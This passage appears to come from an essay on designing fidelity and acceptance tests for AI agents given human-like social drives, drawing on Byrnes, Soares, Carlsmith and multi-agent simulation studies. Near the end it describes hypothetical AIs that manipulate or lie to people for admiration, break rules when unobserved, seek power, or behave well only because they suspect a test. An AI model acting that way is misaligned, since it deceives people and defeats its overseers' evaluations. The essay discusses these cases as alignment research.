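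Byrnes favors other departures from the human design. He thinks the brain's innate detectors for people also respond to charismatic animals, but his gut feeling is that an AI should care specifically about people and treat animals well to the extent that people want it to. He would also let programmers choose whom the AI admires, using software that recognizes those people on video. An agent built this way should fail parts of a fidelity test by design. For example, it might ignore a whimpering dog if it thought no person would mind.

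Even the drives he would keep can lead to bad conduct. According to *Social drives 1*, Sympathy Reward gives people some motive to slip a perfect antidepressant, if one existed, into an unhappy person's drink against their wishes. People mostly don't want to do such things because Approval Reward usually outweighs that motive. A designer who tested only whether agents stop to help strangers might keep strengthening Sympathy Reward until her agent started drugging people, so an acceptance test should include cases in which more sympathy makes an agent behave worse.

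### How human a safe agent has to be

Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, doubts that anything like human kindness would easily arise in a different kind of mind. He argues that kindness helped our ancestors form alliances, but other traits, such as a reputation for honesty, could have served the same purpose. Human kindness also depends on many details, such as how long people's patience lasts and which kinds of cheating they notice. If these details were different in an AI, people might not recognize the result as kindness.

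Soares suggests that people may understand others with the same mental machinery they use to understand themselves, which would explain why it so easily hurts to think about someone else's pain. An AI that represented itself and other people in different ways might know that a man was in pain and feel nothing. Soares also thinks reflection could destroy an AI's kindness. If the AI noticed that it was kind only to people it could see, it might remove the inconsistency by ceasing to be kind to anyone.

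Soares argues mainly against people who hope that training will produce kindness without anyone designing it. Byrnes wants to build the machinery deliberately, so he can aim to copy some of these human quirks. But if small details matter as much as Soares thinks, a rough copy could fail badly, and testers would need a strict test of how closely the copy matches the original.

Carlsmith disputes that safe motives have to be so human. He grants that AIs built with current machine-learning methods may have strange motives. In his view, an AI needs only to follow instructions and refuse to seize power in the situations it will actually face, even if its designers would not be happy to see it pursue its goals without limit.

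He imagines one AI that values honesty and another that values "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in certain cases. The second AI is still safe if the two concepts agree in the cases that matter. Similarly, an image classifier can recognize cats reliably enough even though it misclassifies some altered pictures that a person would get right.

Carlsmith doesn't think the right values would guarantee safety either. A standard argument for AI risk is that almost any ambitious long-term goal gives an AI a reason to seek power, and he points out that this argument also applies when the goals are exactly right. An agent could therefore pass a fidelity test and be unsafe, or fail one and be safe.

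But he accepts that strange motives make conduct harder to predict in new situations, and he thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with such motives to refuse power. Fidelity can help with acceptance here. Nobody can test an agent in every situation, but a designer who knows that its sympathy works like human sympathy can use her knowledge of people to guess where it will fail. Byrnes gives much the same reason for following human templates.

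### Simulated agents that already have social drives

Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, built a simulation of Soares's distinction between knowing about distress and feeling it. They gave each agent an energy level and rewarded it for keeping that level healthy. Their simplest task imitates experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent has food and can eat it or pass it to a partner, who can only wait. At each step, an agent with high energy has a 10% chance of dropping to low energy, where it stays until it eats. The run ends if either agent stays low for ten steps in a row.

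In some versions, the agent with the food shares its partner's discomfort:

D = D(self) + w × D(partner)

The researchers set w at 0.5, so the partner's hunger counts half as much as the agent's own. The agent gets a reward whenever D falls.

Agents that could see their partner's energy level but didn't share its discomfort rarely passed any food, and their runs stayed short. Agents that shared the discomfort learned to pass food, and both partners lasted much longer. Among these agents, those that couldn't see the partner's energy level passed food constantly as a precaution, while those that could see it were more likely to pass food when the partner was hungry. In a larger simulated world, one agent fetched food for a partner that was too weak to move.

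In a further version, the agents had to infer how hungry their partners were from outward displays. Each agent learned how its own displays reflected its energy, then applied this to its partner. The method worked, and it closely resembles Byrnes's empathetic simulations. However, all the agents generated their displays in the same way, so the experiment did not test the difference between minds that worries Soares.

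Yoshida and Man used no human data. They took the idea for the task from the capuchin studies but did not try to match how often monkeys share. They showed that a shared-discomfort drive can produce helping, but not whether human sympathy works this way. Their agents weighed a partner's need at half their own, whereas Crockett's participants paid twice as much to spare a stranger a shock as to spare themselves one. However, food and shocks are too different to compare directly.

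Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025) did compare their agents with people. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* used a video game called Clean Up, in which five players collect apples from an orchard. The apples grow only if somebody keeps a nearby river clean, and nobody can clean and pick apples at the same time. A selfish player would stay in the orchard and let others clean.

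The researchers gave their agents a motive to keep up a good reputation. Besides the reward for apples, each agent receives

r = −α × max(c̄ − c, 0) − β × max(c − c̄, 0)

where c is how much the agent has cleaned recently and c̄ is the group's average. The first term penalizes doing less than average, and the second penalizes doing more, since others are then taking advantage. The researchers drew α from between 2.4 and 3.0 and β from between 0.16 and 0.20. With the middle values, falling one unit below the average costs 2.7, while exceeding it by one unit costs only 0.18. An earlier account of the model, *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (2021), explains that these values vary partly to reflect differences between people.

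The human comparison involved 120 people. In one condition, each player had a distinct color and everyone could see how much each player had cleaned. In the other, the other players all looked alike to each player, who could see only their own contributions. Both people and agents cleaned more when others could identify them. Both also tended to take turns at the river instead of dividing it into territories, although the game allowed either.

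This is much closer to a fidelity test, but the match is less impressive than it sounds. In the anonymous condition, the researchers scrambled the agents' information about who had cleaned, so the reputation drive had no reliable input and a change in behavior was to be expected. Nobody programmed the turn-taking, but Hughes and colleagues suggest that taking turns is easier to learn than keeping to territories, which would make it evidence about the game more than about the drive.

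The effects were also larger in the agents than in people. A standard conversion of the published test statistics implies that identifiability explained about 78% of the otherwise unexplained variation in the agents' cleaning, but 39% in people's. For turn-taking, the figures are about 71% and 9%. People may just be less consistent than the agents, but a tester who wanted a faithful copy would have to check whether that explains the difference.

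The reputation motive somewhat resembles Approval Reward, though this comparison is an interpretation. The motive depends on how much cleaning an agent has done, while Approval Reward depends on what admired people think and feel. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that other mechanisms could produce the same results.

Their study does show why a tester should vary the situation. Earlier researchers had made agents cooperate in Clean Up by penalizing them for earning much more than the others. Hughes and colleagues expect anonymity to make no difference to such agents, because the penalty depends on earnings, not identity. These agents might therefore behave like people when everyone is identifiable but not when everyone is anonymous. A tester with data from only the identifiable condition could not tell which drive was more human.

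### A combined test

A tester could use all three human standards in sequence. The following test is a proposal, not an established method:

1. Match conduct. Put the agent in the same kind of scene many times, varying how hurried it is, who is watching, what it would give up by helping and whether the sufferer is a friend. Check whether its rate of helping rises and falls as people's does.
2. Match judgments. Ask a copy of the agent which acts are right, including some that nobody discussed during its upbringing.
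3. Match later regret. Give another copy, which has already acted, a fixed amount of time and information to look back. Then let it give something up to make a different choice easier next time.
4. Match the conflicts. Check that conduct, judgment and regret disagree where they disagree in people, and about as often.

The last step adds information that the other three leave out. Suppose that 40 out of 100 people stop for a stranger and 80 say that one ought to. The number who walk past against their own judgment could be anywhere from 40, if everyone who stops thinks one ought to, to 60, if the 20 who see no such duty all stop. A simulated population could therefore match both percentages and still contain far too many or too few people who act against their own judgment.

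In the case of the hurried passer-by, the tester might compare three agents. The first has human-like Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward. The second has Approval Reward but no Sympathy Reward. The third has neither, but has learned from human examples to follow a rule to stop for people in distress.

| Test | Correct drives | Missing Sympathy Reward | Rule-following imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
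| Alone, with time to spare | Often stops | Stops less often, out of pride | Stops whenever it recognizes that the rule applies |
| Alone and late | Stops less often | Rarely stops | Stops as before, unless its rule excuses lateness |
| Asked whether one ought to stop | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Asked about an unfamiliar kind of distress | Tends to condemn ignoring it | Has little to go on until it learns what its idols think | Depends on how it applies the rule |
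| Learns that the stranger was only resting | Regrets walking past much less | Regrets it as much, if its idols would still disapprove | Expresses whatever regret it has learned to express |
| Can give something up to leave earlier next time | Often does | Does so if it would be proud to | Does so only if a rule requires it |

These are predictions, and real agents would be harder to tell apart. Different drives can produce the same conduct, and private pride could make the second agent nearly as helpful as the first, so the tester should also record the agents' internal reward signals. An imitation trained on enough human examples would copy the effects of lateness too, so she would have to test it in situations unlike those examples.

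The ranking may change in an acceptance test. The first agent passes the fidelity test but still leaves some strangers on the steps. The imitation doesn't match people because it stops even when it is late, which may be what a designer wants. She would then have to ask, as Carlsmith does, whether the rule still works in unfamiliar situations where failure would be dangerous.

But she may learn from the fidelity test how to improve the first agent. If it walks past strangers because hurry keeps it from noticing them, she can improve its attention without touching its drives. If it notices them and walks on anyway, she could strengthen Sympathy Reward or make punctuality matter less. After either change, she should rerun the test cases in which too much sympathy is harmful.

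### Data, power and the final decision

The combined test needs human data that may not exist in any single dataset. None of the experiments by Darley and Batson, Bostyn's group, or Nielsen and Rehbeck recorded conduct, judgment and later regret about the same act of helping or harming. Combining studies of different people would give three sets of percentages but wouldn't show who acted against their own judgment.

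She would need a new study that asked people for their judgments, staged the scene some weeks later and then interviewed them. To estimate the share of passers-by who regret walking on to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, she would need about 96 people who walked on in each condition. With eight conditions and 45% of participants stopping to help, that comes to about 1,400 people, compared with the 40 Darley and Batson analyzed. Even then, giving a judgment might change what some participants did weeks later.

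A perfect match with these people might not carry over to a much more powerful agent. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes presents a debate about this between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist thinks Approval Reward makes people cooperate because they have comparable power and can catch and shame one another. A superintelligent AI that wanted admiration could brainwash people into adoring it, and might devise lies that nobody could detect.

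The optimist replies that people also take pride in virtues when nobody is watching. He mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who he thinks stayed "pretty sane and humble" despite having "plenty of power" for 30 years. One politician is weak evidence about superintelligent machines. Byrnes concludes that some virtuous motives can survive extreme differences in power, but only if the agent acquires them in the right way.

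Byrnes's *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* contains a thought experiment that a tester could adapt. An all-powerful being called Omega offers Byrnes secret bargains that harm aliens he will never meet. He accepts the first, which prevents 100,000 people from contracting HIV but puts a speck of dust in one alien's eye. The offers get worse every day until Omega offers him a small bubble tea for his spouse in exchange for destroying a planet of billions, which he refuses even though nobody would ever know.

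Byrnes thinks he refuses because he finds the thought of the aliens' suffering itself unpleasant. An AI whose reward depended only on observable conduct would have no such reason, and it would learn that it can gain by breaking rules as long as nobody finds out. Byrnes has since revised part of his account of how compassion avoids this problem, and now emphasizes that the reward has to respond to the right thing, in this case the belief that the aliens are happy.

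A tester could offer a simulated agent similar bargains and give it more power each time. An agent restrained only by fear of discovery should start accepting terrible bargains once it is sure nobody can find out. But a capable agent might suspect a test and refuse the bargains to make a good impression. Carlsmith treats this as a separate problem, because an AI that behaves well to mislead its designers gives them no evidence about what it would do with real power.

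Finally, someone has to decide which agents to accept, and human data can't determine the answer. Suppose an agent ignores the whimpering dog because no person minds. A designer who shares Byrnes's preference might accept it, while one who thinks animals matter in their own right might reject it, even if they agree on every measurement. They could also disagree about how late an agent should be willing to be for a stranger, or how much it may favor its friends. Byrnes wants any plan to sound reasonable enough that people will follow it, which rules out some answers but leaves many. As with the choice of measures, designers should decide what they will accept before they see the results, because after years of work they may be tempted to accept whatever agent they have.
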